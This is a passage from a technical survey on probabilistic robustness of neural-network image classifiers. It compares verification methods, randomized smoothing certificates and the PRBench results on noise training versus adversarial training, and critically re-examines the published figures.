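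If a statistical verdict is acceptable, plain sampling is much simpler. For a network of any size, 180 draws without a label change show with 99.99% confidence that p is at most 5%. BaB-prob would have an advantage if it computed the branch probabilities exactly, or if the threshold were so small that plain sampling needed billions of draws, but these experiments test neither case.

### Probabilistic hulls

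*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to dividing the input space, but chooses the cuts more carefully. The method takes the undecided box of inputs, or "hull", with the highest probability, samples inputs from it, and keeps mostly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. It then fits a regression tree, a series of cuts that separates high values from low ones, to these samples. The cuts divide the hull into smaller hulls, and the method uses CROWN to try to prove that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

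The method uses random samples only to choose where to cut, and the proofs come from CROWN, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but can't make the answer wrong. For Gaussian noise, the probability of a box has a simple formula and needs no Monte Carlo estimate. The method gives a guaranteed range for p.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, the range was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. An implementation of PV's basic strategy, which halves the longest side of each box, didn't finish within two hours on any of them. ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs through the network, gave wider ranges on all nine. For one network, the hulls give an upper bound of 1.5% on p, and ProbStar gives a lower bound of 0.3%.

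Even so, sampling gives a narrower range if the user accepts a small chance of error. When p is 1%, 10,000 draws give a 99% confidence interval about half a percentage point wide. The hulls also become less effective with more inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 units, the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of hulls can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

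### Sampling inside a proof

PT-LiRPA, proposed by Marzari and colleagues, puts sampling inside a deterministic verifier. A narrower input range gives a tighter linear bound on a ReLU unit, but a deterministic verifier has to use a range that it can prove, which is often too wide. PT-LiRPA instead runs up to 350,000 random perturbations through the network, records the smallest and largest input to each unit, and uses these sampled ranges for bound propagation and branching. In the small network with outputs from −33 to about 18.9, this improves CROWN's lower bound from −42 to −34.4.

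Sampled ranges can be too narrow, though never too wide, and the proof may fail when they are. Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees to account for this. The simpler one is that, with a chosen confidence, the bounds hold for at least a share R of all perturbations. If the bounds then show a positive lead, p is at most 1 − R.

A tester can prove the same thing with far fewer samples by checking the labels directly. With 350,000 samples for each unit of a 2,000-unit network, Marzari and colleagues' formula gives an R of 93% at 99% confidence, so p is at most 7%. If 350,000 plain draws in total produce no label change, p is at most 0.0013% at the same confidence. For a network with 45,000 units, the formula gives no guarantee, because the allowances for the separate units add up to more than 100%.

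The other guarantee is meant to cover every perturbation. It requires widening each sampled range by a margin, calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most q, by the union bound all the ranges in a network with m units are right with probability at least 1 − 2mq.

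With 1,000 units, 99% confidence requires q = 0.000005. In the experiment that measured the margins, Marzari and colleagues used q = 0.01, which is too large for the union bound to give any guarantee on a network of that size. The margins averaged about 8% to 10% of the most extreme sampled value. By their formula, the smaller q would make the margins about 2,000 times wider, which would probably cancel any gain from sampling. In later experiments, they report at least 99% confidence for the whole network, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow ranges they obtained.

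The method also assumes that the true extremes can be estimated from the sampled ones. With many pixels, the true extremes can lie far beyond the samples. In the 784-pixel sum from the first section, an attack moves the total by 78.4, while the largest of 350,000 random changes moves it by about 7.5. The margin has to cover that difference, but it is calculated only from the spacing of the samples. The estimate can fall short even with two inputs. When Marzari and colleagues applied the widened ranges directly to the output of their small network, without bound propagation, the upper limit was 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of about 18.9.

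On the competition problems, α,β-CROWN with PT-LiRPA decided all eight that α,β-CROWN alone had left open, and classified them all as robust. It reduced the total time from 26 to 7 minutes on the CIFAR-10 problems and from 24 to 7 minutes on TinyImageNet. On the problems that α,β-CROWN had already decided, it produced the same numbers of robust and non-robust verdicts. This is encouraging, but there are no exact answers against which to check the eight new verdicts. An adversarial example would conclusively show non-robustness, but a "robust" verdict from PT-LiRPA is best treated as a well-supported estimate, because its 99% figure depends on assumptions that nobody has checked for these networks.

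### The methods compared

In the table, "units" are ReLU or similar units, and the sizes come from the experiments described above. A method may have solved only some of the problems on its largest network.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Kind of guarantee | Main cost driver | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVERO | Is p at most θ, or above θ + η? | Labels only | Statistical, with error probability δ | Small θ and η | 50 million units |
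| Splitting (Webb and colleagues) | How large is p? | Class scores | No bound on the error; violations found are certain | Number of levels and moves | 2 million parameters |
| ERAN with DeepZono | Can any perturbation change the label? | Weights | Sound, incomplete | Network size | 88,500 units |
| α,β-CROWN | Can any perturbation change the label? | Weights | Sound, and complete with unlimited time | Number of units to split | 17 convolutional layers |
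| PROVEN | Is p below a limit? | Weights | Sound, incomplete | Network size | 10,240 units |
| Semidefinite method | Is p below a limit? | Weights | Sound, incomplete | Memory | About 20 units |
| Probabilistic hulls | In what range is p? | Weights | Guaranteed range | Number of inputs | 300 units, 5 inputs |
| BaB-prob | Is p below a limit? | Weights | Sound and complete in theory, statistical in the experiments | Number of units to split | 10,240 units |
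| PT-LiRPA | Can any perturbation change the label? | Weights | Stated confidence of 99%, based on assumptions about extremes | Number of units to split | 17 convolutional layers |

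## What noise failures say about the nearest adversarial example

When the boundary between two labels is flat, the violation probability p determines the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, which is useful for networks too large for deterministic verifiers. For boundaries of other shapes, the same p can occur with a distance close to zero or with one greater than the length of the noise vector.

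### A flat boundary

The calculation is simplest for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal amount with spread σ to every pixel, and for distances in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is normal with spread σ, however many pixels there are, and the label changes when it exceeds r. So

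p = Φ(−r/σ), or equivalently r = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The two-pixel picture (0.58, 0.60) is 0.127 from its boundary, so noise with σ = 0.05 changes its label 0.5% of the time.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input dimensions. If noise with σ = 0.1 changes its label once in a thousand draws, the boundary is 0.1 × 3.09 = 0.31 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −3.09. A typical noise sample has length σ√3072 ≈ 5.5, about 18 times that distance. With only three dimensions, a typical sample would have length 0.17, too short to reach the boundary.

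Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising. If a network's boundaries were flat and it sometimes failed under large random noise, it would have errors much closer to the image than the noisy samples are. Reducing the failure rate moves the boundary away only slowly. With σ = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.31 for p = 10⁻³, 0.48 for p = 10⁻⁶ and 0.60 for p = 10⁻⁹, so cutting p by a factor of a million less than doubles the distance.

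The formula assumes equally strong noise in every direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also covers noise that is correlated between pixels. For such noise, p depends on the spread in the direction of the boundary. Suppose a change in lighting shifts all 3,072 values together by a normally distributed amount with spread 0.1, and the boundary lies in that direction. The spread towards the boundary is then 5.5, compared with 0.1 for independent noise, and p for a boundary at distance 0.31 rises from 0.1% to 48%.

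### An argument that needs no flat boundary

Ford and colleagues also give an argument that holds for a boundary of any shape:

1. Add Gaussian noise with spread σ to an image many times, which gives a cloud of noisy images.
2. Let E, the error set, contain every picture that the network gets wrong. (The argument assumes that noise never changes what the picture really shows.) A noisy image lands in E with probability p, which is below one half.
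3. Enlarge E by adding every point within a distance t of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a noisy image lands in the enlarged set with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t/σ).
4. Choose t = −σΦ⁻¹(p). The probability in step 3 is then at least Φ(0), which is one half.

So at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. This result depends mainly on the inequality in step 3, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) also uses as its main tool. Among all sets with the same probability under Gaussian noise, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when enlarged by a given distance, so a flat boundary is the best case for noisy images.

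With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.31 of an error, at least 90% are within 0.44, and at least 99% are within 0.54. These bounds depend on the network only through p.

But it bounds the distance from typical noisy images, not from the original. The two distances are equal when the boundary is flat, so they are easy to confuse. The original is 5.5 away from a typical noisy image, at the centre of the cloud, where step 3 doesn't restrict the classifier's behaviour.

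### Three error sets with the same p

Here are three error sets around the same photograph, each with a p of 0.1% at σ = 0.1:

| Error set | Distance from the original image | Distance from the median noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond a flat boundary | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A shell: everything more than 5.76 away | 5.76 | 0.22 |
| A flat layer 0.00025 thick | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The shell contains the longest 0.1% of noise samples. It satisfies the isoperimetric inequality because typical noisy images lie just inside it, but the nearest adversarial example is 5.76 from the original image. No error set with the same p can be further from the original image, so a p of 0.1% proves only that some error exists within 5.76, which is more than the length of a typical noise sample.

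The thin layer is the dangerous case because it could lie at any distance from the original and still be thin or small enough to make p arbitrarily low. A run of 4,603 draws without a label change shows with 99% confidence that p is at most 0.1%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 0.31 away, but without an assumption about the boundary's shape, the run doesn't establish any safe distance.

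### How flat real boundaries are

Whether p is informative in practice therefore depends on the shapes of the error regions in trained networks. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. For most images, the distance PGD found was close to the prediction. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

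PGD can overstate the distance to the nearest error, so the experiment is good evidence that errors are at least as near as the noise failures suggest, but poor evidence that none are nearer. In one of the paper's illustrations, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a photograph of a panda to be classified as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any label found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Either the noise also produced "indri" very often, or the boundary with that class was far from flat.

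They also tested the isoperimetric bound, using 1,000 noisy copies of each image. On all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error found was close to the largest the bound allows. A developer would have to reduce p to move errors much further from noisy images, and reducing p is hard. For a network trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images still had a p of at least 0.1%.

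Earlier work studied how much longer random noise must be than the shortest successful attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed a clear gap between the two lengths. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis from linear classifiers to curved boundaries. Because random changes mostly cancel, noise in d dimensions must be about √d times as long as the shortest attack to cross a nearly flat boundary. That factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for ImageNet.

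They also considered an attacker who can use only a random subset of m independent directions but chooses the worst perturbation among them. The factor then falls to √(d/m). An attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be hard to see.

On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction. However, the smallest m tested was a hundredth of d, so the measurements don't cover purely random noise, where m is 1. The proof also requires flatter boundaries as m shrinks. For m = 1 and 3,072 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times its distance from the image. The shell doesn't meet this condition because its radius of curvature equals its distance from the image.

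Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball of radius R. If a flat boundary lies at distance r, the chance of crossing it is at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

In 3,072 dimensions, with the boundary a tenth of the radius away, a random draw has a one in ten million chance of crossing it. Finding the boundary by random draws would therefore take millions of runs of the network, although an attacker with gradients finds it easily.

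Their own experiments show that the formula is rough for real networks. They drew noise from balls ten times the size of the shortest attack they had found, on networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, 2,000 draws changed the label of 41% of the images that could be attacked. The formula's upper limit is 0.02%. Curved boundaries could explain this, but so could a modest error in the attack distances. If the attacks were about 1.6 times longer than necessary, flat boundaries would produce roughly the observed rate. A small error in distance corresponds to a huge error in p, which is one reason to be careful when converting between them.

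In some networks, the error rate in noise does not indicate how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small ℓ∞ changes better than an ordinary network, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it labelled 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The robust network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few of them, and Gaussian noise includes some large ones.

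When noise changes a label at a measurable rate, there are probably adversarial examples much closer to the input than the noisy samples are. The nearest adversarial example may still be very close even if noise rarely or never changes the label.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can give a safe distance, but only if we change the classifier. Randomized smoothing, the voting defence mentioned earlier, replaces the original "base" network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the base network gives most often to the input x plus Gaussian noise.

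Let p_A be the probability that the base network returns the winning label A on a noisy copy of x. In the notation used so far, p_A is 1 − p if A is also the label without noise. Cohen and colleagues derive a safe radius from p_A and σ alone. Suppose an attacker shifts x by a distance r. The noise is now centred on the shifted image, and A still wins the vote if its probability there is above one half. Since only p_A is known, the radius must hold for every base network with that p_A, so they find the one for which the shift lowers A's probability most.

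Moving the centre makes points ahead of the shift more likely and points behind it less likely, and how much so depends only on how far ahead or behind they lie. The worst base network therefore assigns A to the points furthest behind and the rival label to those furthest ahead. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Before the shift, A must have probability p_A, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. Afterwards it is r closer, and A has probability

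Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

This is above one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

For a p_A of 99.9% and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.31, which equals the distance to the base network's nearest error calculated earlier by assuming a flat boundary. The smoothed classifier's nearest error is provably at least 0.31 away whatever the base network looks like, because a flat boundary is the worst case. For example, the base network mislabels an image in the middle of the thin layer of errors at 0.01, but nearly all of the image's noisy copies land outside the layer, so the vote is still right.

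The radius can't be improved without more information about the network. If the base network is linear, the vote never changes a label, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. For the two-pixel picture and σ = 0.05, the formula again gives 0.127.

A version with two probabilities replaces the radius with (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the runner-up's probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the two. The simpler radius is useless when p_A is one half or less, which can happen when strong noise spreads the votes over many labels. With p_A at 40% and p_B at 10%, the two-probability version still gives 0.51σ.

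### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most probable label, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that label's probability. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

In the best case, all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. With an allowed error probability of 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.9931%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81, the certified radius is about 3.8σ. No image can get a larger radius from 100,000 copies at this error probability, even if the base network gives every image the same label.

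More samples extend the radius very slowly. A radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 unanimous samples, 4σ takes 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. The practical way to certify larger radii is to use stronger noise, and this costs accuracy because the base network has to recognise the noisy pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, for 37% at 1.0 with σ = 0.5, and for 12% at 3.0 with σ = 1. Accuracy without any certificate fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%. (They also list 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples can't certify more than 1.9 at that noise level, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.)

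These radii are small for pictures of this size. A 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of the smallest step in an image file. The change that made a classifier label Goodfellow and colleagues' panda as a gibbon, at 0.007 per value, would have a length of about 2.7.

Smoothing can also certify much less than the true distance. In the shell example, the base network has no error within 5.76, but with 100,000 samples the certified radius peaks at about 0.37, when σ is just under 0.1. At σ = 0.104, half of the noisy copies land in the shell and the radius drops to zero. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes this as a general problem for labels that occupy a bounded region. The largest certifiable radius shrinks as the dimension grows, and with too much noise the smoothed classifier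 no longer predicts the label anywhere.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the thin-layer example, someone who certifies a radius of 0.31 but then runs the base network once per image to save time is still exposed to the error at distance 0.01. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to predictors with random outputs, lists the same restriction among its limitations. This restriction rules out the method where the smoothed output has to match the base model's, as in physical simulations.

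A deployed system can't run the ideal smoothed classifier because it must estimate the vote from a finite number of noisy copies. Predicting this way takes much less computation than certifying. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't change the winner of the ideal vote but can make the vote nearly even, so the system abstains much more often.

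A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, and it doesn't show that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to describing it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a large certified radius. This matters when the original label was wrong or the attacker moved the image farther than that radius. If the attacker stayed within it, the ball around the altered image includes the original, so both have the same label. Cullen and colleagues add that published radii help attackers, who learn which regions they needn't search.

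### Costs and limits in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying the 50,000 pictures in the validation set would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Stopping early or using fewer samples for easy images reduces the average computation, but each image still needs many runs. Larger models need more computation, and researchers now apply smoothing to models that process both pictures and text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says the usual number of samples is in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

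For their own remedy, Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image in one run. They sample a set of calibration images in the ordinary way, measure how far the second network overstates p_A, and subtract a fixed offset from its predictions, large enough to cancel the overstatement on all but a chosen share of those images. The share of correct labels they could certify stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the computation saved made up for the extra training after about 100,000 images.

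The guarantee is weaker, though, because it holds only on average over inputs, as ProxC's does, and assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker's altered image violates that assumption, and the attacker may also be able to fool the second network. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because it draws fresh noise around each image it receives. ProxC's calibration explicitly allows for altered images.

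*LipNeXt* (2026) objects instead that smoothing always leaves some chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1%, which is unacceptable where security must be absolute. It also claims that lowering this chance takes far more samples, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. With 100,000 unanimous samples, reducing the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and tripling the samples restores the original radius.

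The complaint about running time is stronger. LipNeXt limits how fast the network's scores can change with the input, so a single run gives a deterministic certificate. The design has scaled to billions of parameters. Such networks need special architectures, whereas smoothing accepts any base network. They have also often certified less than smoothing. In a comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified a correct label for 56% of images and a deterministic method from 2023 for 35%, though the two used different networks.

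Smoothing can use any base network in theory, but an ordinary one usually classifies noisy images poorly and yields hardly any certificates. Developers therefore train the network on noisy images. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), this training takes more computation, lowers accuracy on clean images and prevents developers from directly certifying models already in use. Standard smoothing also adds equally strong noise to every pixel, although some pixels matter more to the label than others. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes varying the noise from pixel to pixel.

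Reported progress in training may also be partly an artefact of the metric, because researchers often compare methods by the average certified radius over a test set. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average, and that the average is extremely sensitive to gains on easy images. They found that existing training methods had raised the average while making networks less robust on hard images. They matched the best published average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training. They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test images instead, which amounts to the cumulative robustness curve for Gaussian noise.

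## Evidence on whether probabilistic robustness protects against attackers

Without randomized smoothing, a low violation probability p doesn't guarantee any distance within which attacks must fail, unless we know the shape of the network's decision boundaries. We therefore need experiments to find out whether networks that resist random noise also resist attackers. The largest set of measurements comes from PRBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in 2026.

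### What PRBench measured

The benchmark's 229 networks cover seven image datasets, ten network designs and 13 training methods. To measure resistance to noise, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations around every test image that a network labelled correctly. They report the average share of perturbations that left the label unchanged, and ProbAcc, the share of images whose p is within a limit. To measure resistance to attack, they report accuracy over all test images under PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

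Here are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of ℓ∞ radius 8/255, or about 0.03:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Labels kept under noise | Images with p ≤ 1% | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Tail risk | 89.9% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 44.0% |
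| On PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

The training attacks had a radius of 8/255, and the test attacks probably did too. In a separate study that used this radius for its test attacks, a ResNet-18 trained on PGD attacks had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, close to PRBench's 49.5%.

The normally trained network passes the 1% limit on nine out of ten of the images it labels correctly, but 20 steps of PGD make it mislabel every test image. Training on noise raises the pass rate to 95%, but the same attack still makes the network mislabel every test image.

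The contrast is even greater between different designs. A large vision transformer trained on uniform noise kept 99.5% of its labels under noise, and 97.93% of its images met the 1% limit. A ResNet-18 trained with adversarial logit pairing, a variant of training on attacks, scored slightly lower on both measures, with 99.3% and 97.85%. Although the noise results gave no reason to prefer the ResNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48%, while the transformer's was 0%.

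The ProbAcc figures are estimates, not statistical certificates. With 100 draws, an image meets the 1% limit if at most one draw changes its label, and an image with a p of 3% passes this test about a fifth of the time. One change in 100 draws shows only that p is at most about 6.5%, at 99% confidence. More draws would make the figures more precise, but sampling error could hardly explain a difference of 48 percentage points under attack.

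### Why the benefit runs one way

In PRBench, training on attacks improves resistance to both noise and attacks, while training on noise improves little besides resistance to noise. The same pattern appears on handwritten digits with a noise radius of 0.3. Under noise, classifiers keep 99.2% of their labels after normal training, 99.8% after noise training and 99.9% after PGD training, which trains on attacks. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 0% after normal or noise training and 91% after PGD training.

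A flat decision boundary illustrates why robustness to random noise may not protect against an attacker. Uniform noise of radius 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 in each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values. If the boundary is 0.042 away in the ℓ2 norm (2.33 standard deviations), only 1% of draws cross it. An attacker can change every value by the full 8/255. If all the values matter equally to the label, this can move the image 1.74 directly toward the boundary, far more than the 0.042 needed to cross it.

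A network can therefore meet the 1% limit even if its decision boundaries are only about a fortieth as far from the images as they must be to resist the attack. Training on random noise does little to move the boundaries further out, because the noisy training images rarely land there. Training on attacks moves them far enough out that random noise rarely reaches them. The calculation explains the direction of the result, although real boundaries are curved and many images are still easy to attack in the attack-trained network.

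### Is the improvement free?

Training on attacks lowers ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100, although Zhang and colleagues say that it improves probabilistic robustness "for free". PRBench's noise scores don't show this drop because they leave out every image that the network mislabels without noise.

Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy puts those images back. The result is the share of all test images, each with one random perturbation, that the network labels correctly both before and after the noise:

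| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| On Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

By this count, the network trained on Gaussian noise does better at the three smaller radii and equally well at the largest. It also trained in about a tenth of the time, if Gaussian noise is as quick to draw as uniform noise (3 seconds per pass through the training images, against 30).

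PRBench corrects Robey and colleagues' version of ProbAcc because of the same issue. Robey's code included images that the network mislabelled before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues exclude these images so that a wrong label that stays the same under perturbation can't count as robust. But Robey's published figures compare predictions with the true label, so such a label already counted as a failure.

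At the 1% limit, PRBench reports a ProbAcc of 98.0% for the PGD-trained network, while Robey and colleagues reported 82.3% for theirs. The two results nearly agree once PRBench's figure is multiplied by clean accuracy, which lowers it to 82.2%. The same adjustment lowers the figure for the network trained on uniform noise from 94.9% to 89.4%, but moves that network into first place among the five in the first table. Leaving out clean accuracy, as PRBench does, is a reasonable way to isolate robustness, but it also changes which training method ranks first.

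PRBench's measure of overfitting seems to include images that the network misclassifies even without noise. The measure subtracts the noise score on test images from the score on training images, and it is 11.4 points for PGD training. If both scores left out the misclassified images, the test score would be 99.6% and the gap could be at most 0.4 points. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the network's ordinary mistakes on images it was not trained on.

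Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest from their results that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at p. Their suggestion is convincing for a developer who has to worry about attackers anyway. But a developer who followed it and faced only mild sensor noise would give up 11 points of accuracy for protection that noise training provides with a smaller loss.

### Training on the worst few draws

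Noise training minimises the average loss over random perturbations, where the loss is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. This average can be low even when a few perturbations cause a high loss, so Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022 to minimise the average loss over only the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

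Suppose 20 perturbations of an image give 18 losses of 0.1, one of 2 and one of 4. The ordinary average is 0.39, the average of the worst tenth is 3, and the maximum is 4. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes how changing ρ moves the objective between the average case and the worst case. To compute the tail average without sorting the losses, one can minimise

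α + E[max(L − α, 0)] / ρ

over α, where L is the loss. The best α is the loss that only a fraction ρ of draws exceed. The formula suits the gradient methods that train networks, whereas p itself jumps in steps as labels change and gives them nothing to follow.

If L is the usual cross-entropy loss, a tail average below 0.69 also guarantees that p is below ρ. When the network mislabels an image, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If p were ρ or more, every draw in the worst fraction ρ would have at least that loss, and so would their average.

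In training, though, the tail average is estimated from a random sample of perturbations. PRBench drew 20 per image, as Robey and colleagues had. When ρ is 1%, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is among the worst 1% of perturbations.

Robey and colleagues reported that tail-risk training balanced average and worst-case performance well and required considerably less computation than training on attacks. PRBench found neither advantage for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Tail-risk training took 61 seconds per pass, twice as long as PGD training, and training with plain uniform noise gave better results than tail-risk training on clean images and under noise.

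The tail-risk network seemed to resist one attack, keeping 33% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while the noise-trained network kept almost none. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, also standard, reduced the tail-risk network's accuracy to 0%, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its resistance to attack.

### Training on large pockets of errors

AT-PR, which Yi Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, still trains on adversarial examples but selects them to lower p. For each training image, it runs PGD from several random starting points (five in PRBench) to find several adversarial examples. It then estimates the size of the neighbourhood around each one that contains only adversarial examples, and trains on the one with the largest neighbourhood. The idea is that removing a large pocket of errors lowers p more than removing a small one.

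In PRBench, AT-PR kept slightly more labels unchanged under noise than PGD training did. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points lower, and it took more than five times as long. The advantage in clean accuracy may depend on the training set-up, because a later comparison found clean accuracy of 80.3% for AT-PR and 82.0% for PGD training.

That comparison comes from Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, who propose a method of their own, PAT. They start from an upper bound on p:

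p ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at which the label is wrong)

This is Markov's inequality. They write it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, but in their proof the terms add up to this ratio. Since the smallest loss is at least 0.69, an average loss of 0.05 would mean that p is at most 7.2%.

Noise training lowers the bound by lowering the average loss under random noise. PAT also aims to lower this average, but it trains on adversarial examples found with Langevin dynamics, a search that follows the gradient while adding random noise at each step. It gives examples with higher loss less weight, to correct for the search being directed toward high losses. With the theoretically correct weights and enough examples per image, the training step is the same as for random noise.

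In practice, PAT generates only one example per image, so the correct weights would nearly eliminate the hard images. With the experiments' settings, an example with a loss of 10 would get 1.5% of the weight of an example with no loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore reduce the exponent from 0.42 to 0.001, which raises the relative weight to 99%. They prove that a looser version of the bound still holds, but the resulting method is very close to unweighted training on attacked images.

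They tested it under noise with radii up to 0.2, more than six times the attack radius of 8/255. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Labels kept, radius 0.1 | Labels kept, radius 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0% | 95.3% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 95.3% | 78.2% | 40.6% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 32.5% |

PAT gains 3.6 points under the strongest noise but loses 13 points under attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss consistent with their theory, since the weights stop the network from concentrating on extreme cases. Resistance to noise can therefore rise while resistance to attack falls, even among networks that were all trained on attacked images.

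The evidence that the weights themselves matter is weak. On CIFAR-100, adding the weights raised the noise score at radius 0.2 from 64.0% to 67.1% for one network and left it at 59.8% for another. Weights that differ by about 1% are unlikely to produce a three-point gain, and chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause. In the same tests, adding the weights to a simple one-step attack method raised one network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 43%, which suggests that individual runs can vary greatly.

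### Do certified radii predict attack distances?

PRBench compares whole networks, but testers can also use p to find out which images are easy to attack on a given network. For each image, they can search for the largest noise radius at which a sampling method still certifies a low p, and compare that radius with the distance at which an attack first succeeds.

Two groups did this, and their results differed on ImageNet. Baluta and colleagues, using PROVERO, found that the correlation between the two distances averaged 0.86 for PGD and was 0.79 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues, using ProCerDCL, also found strong correlations on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, but correlations near zero on ImageNet ResNets.

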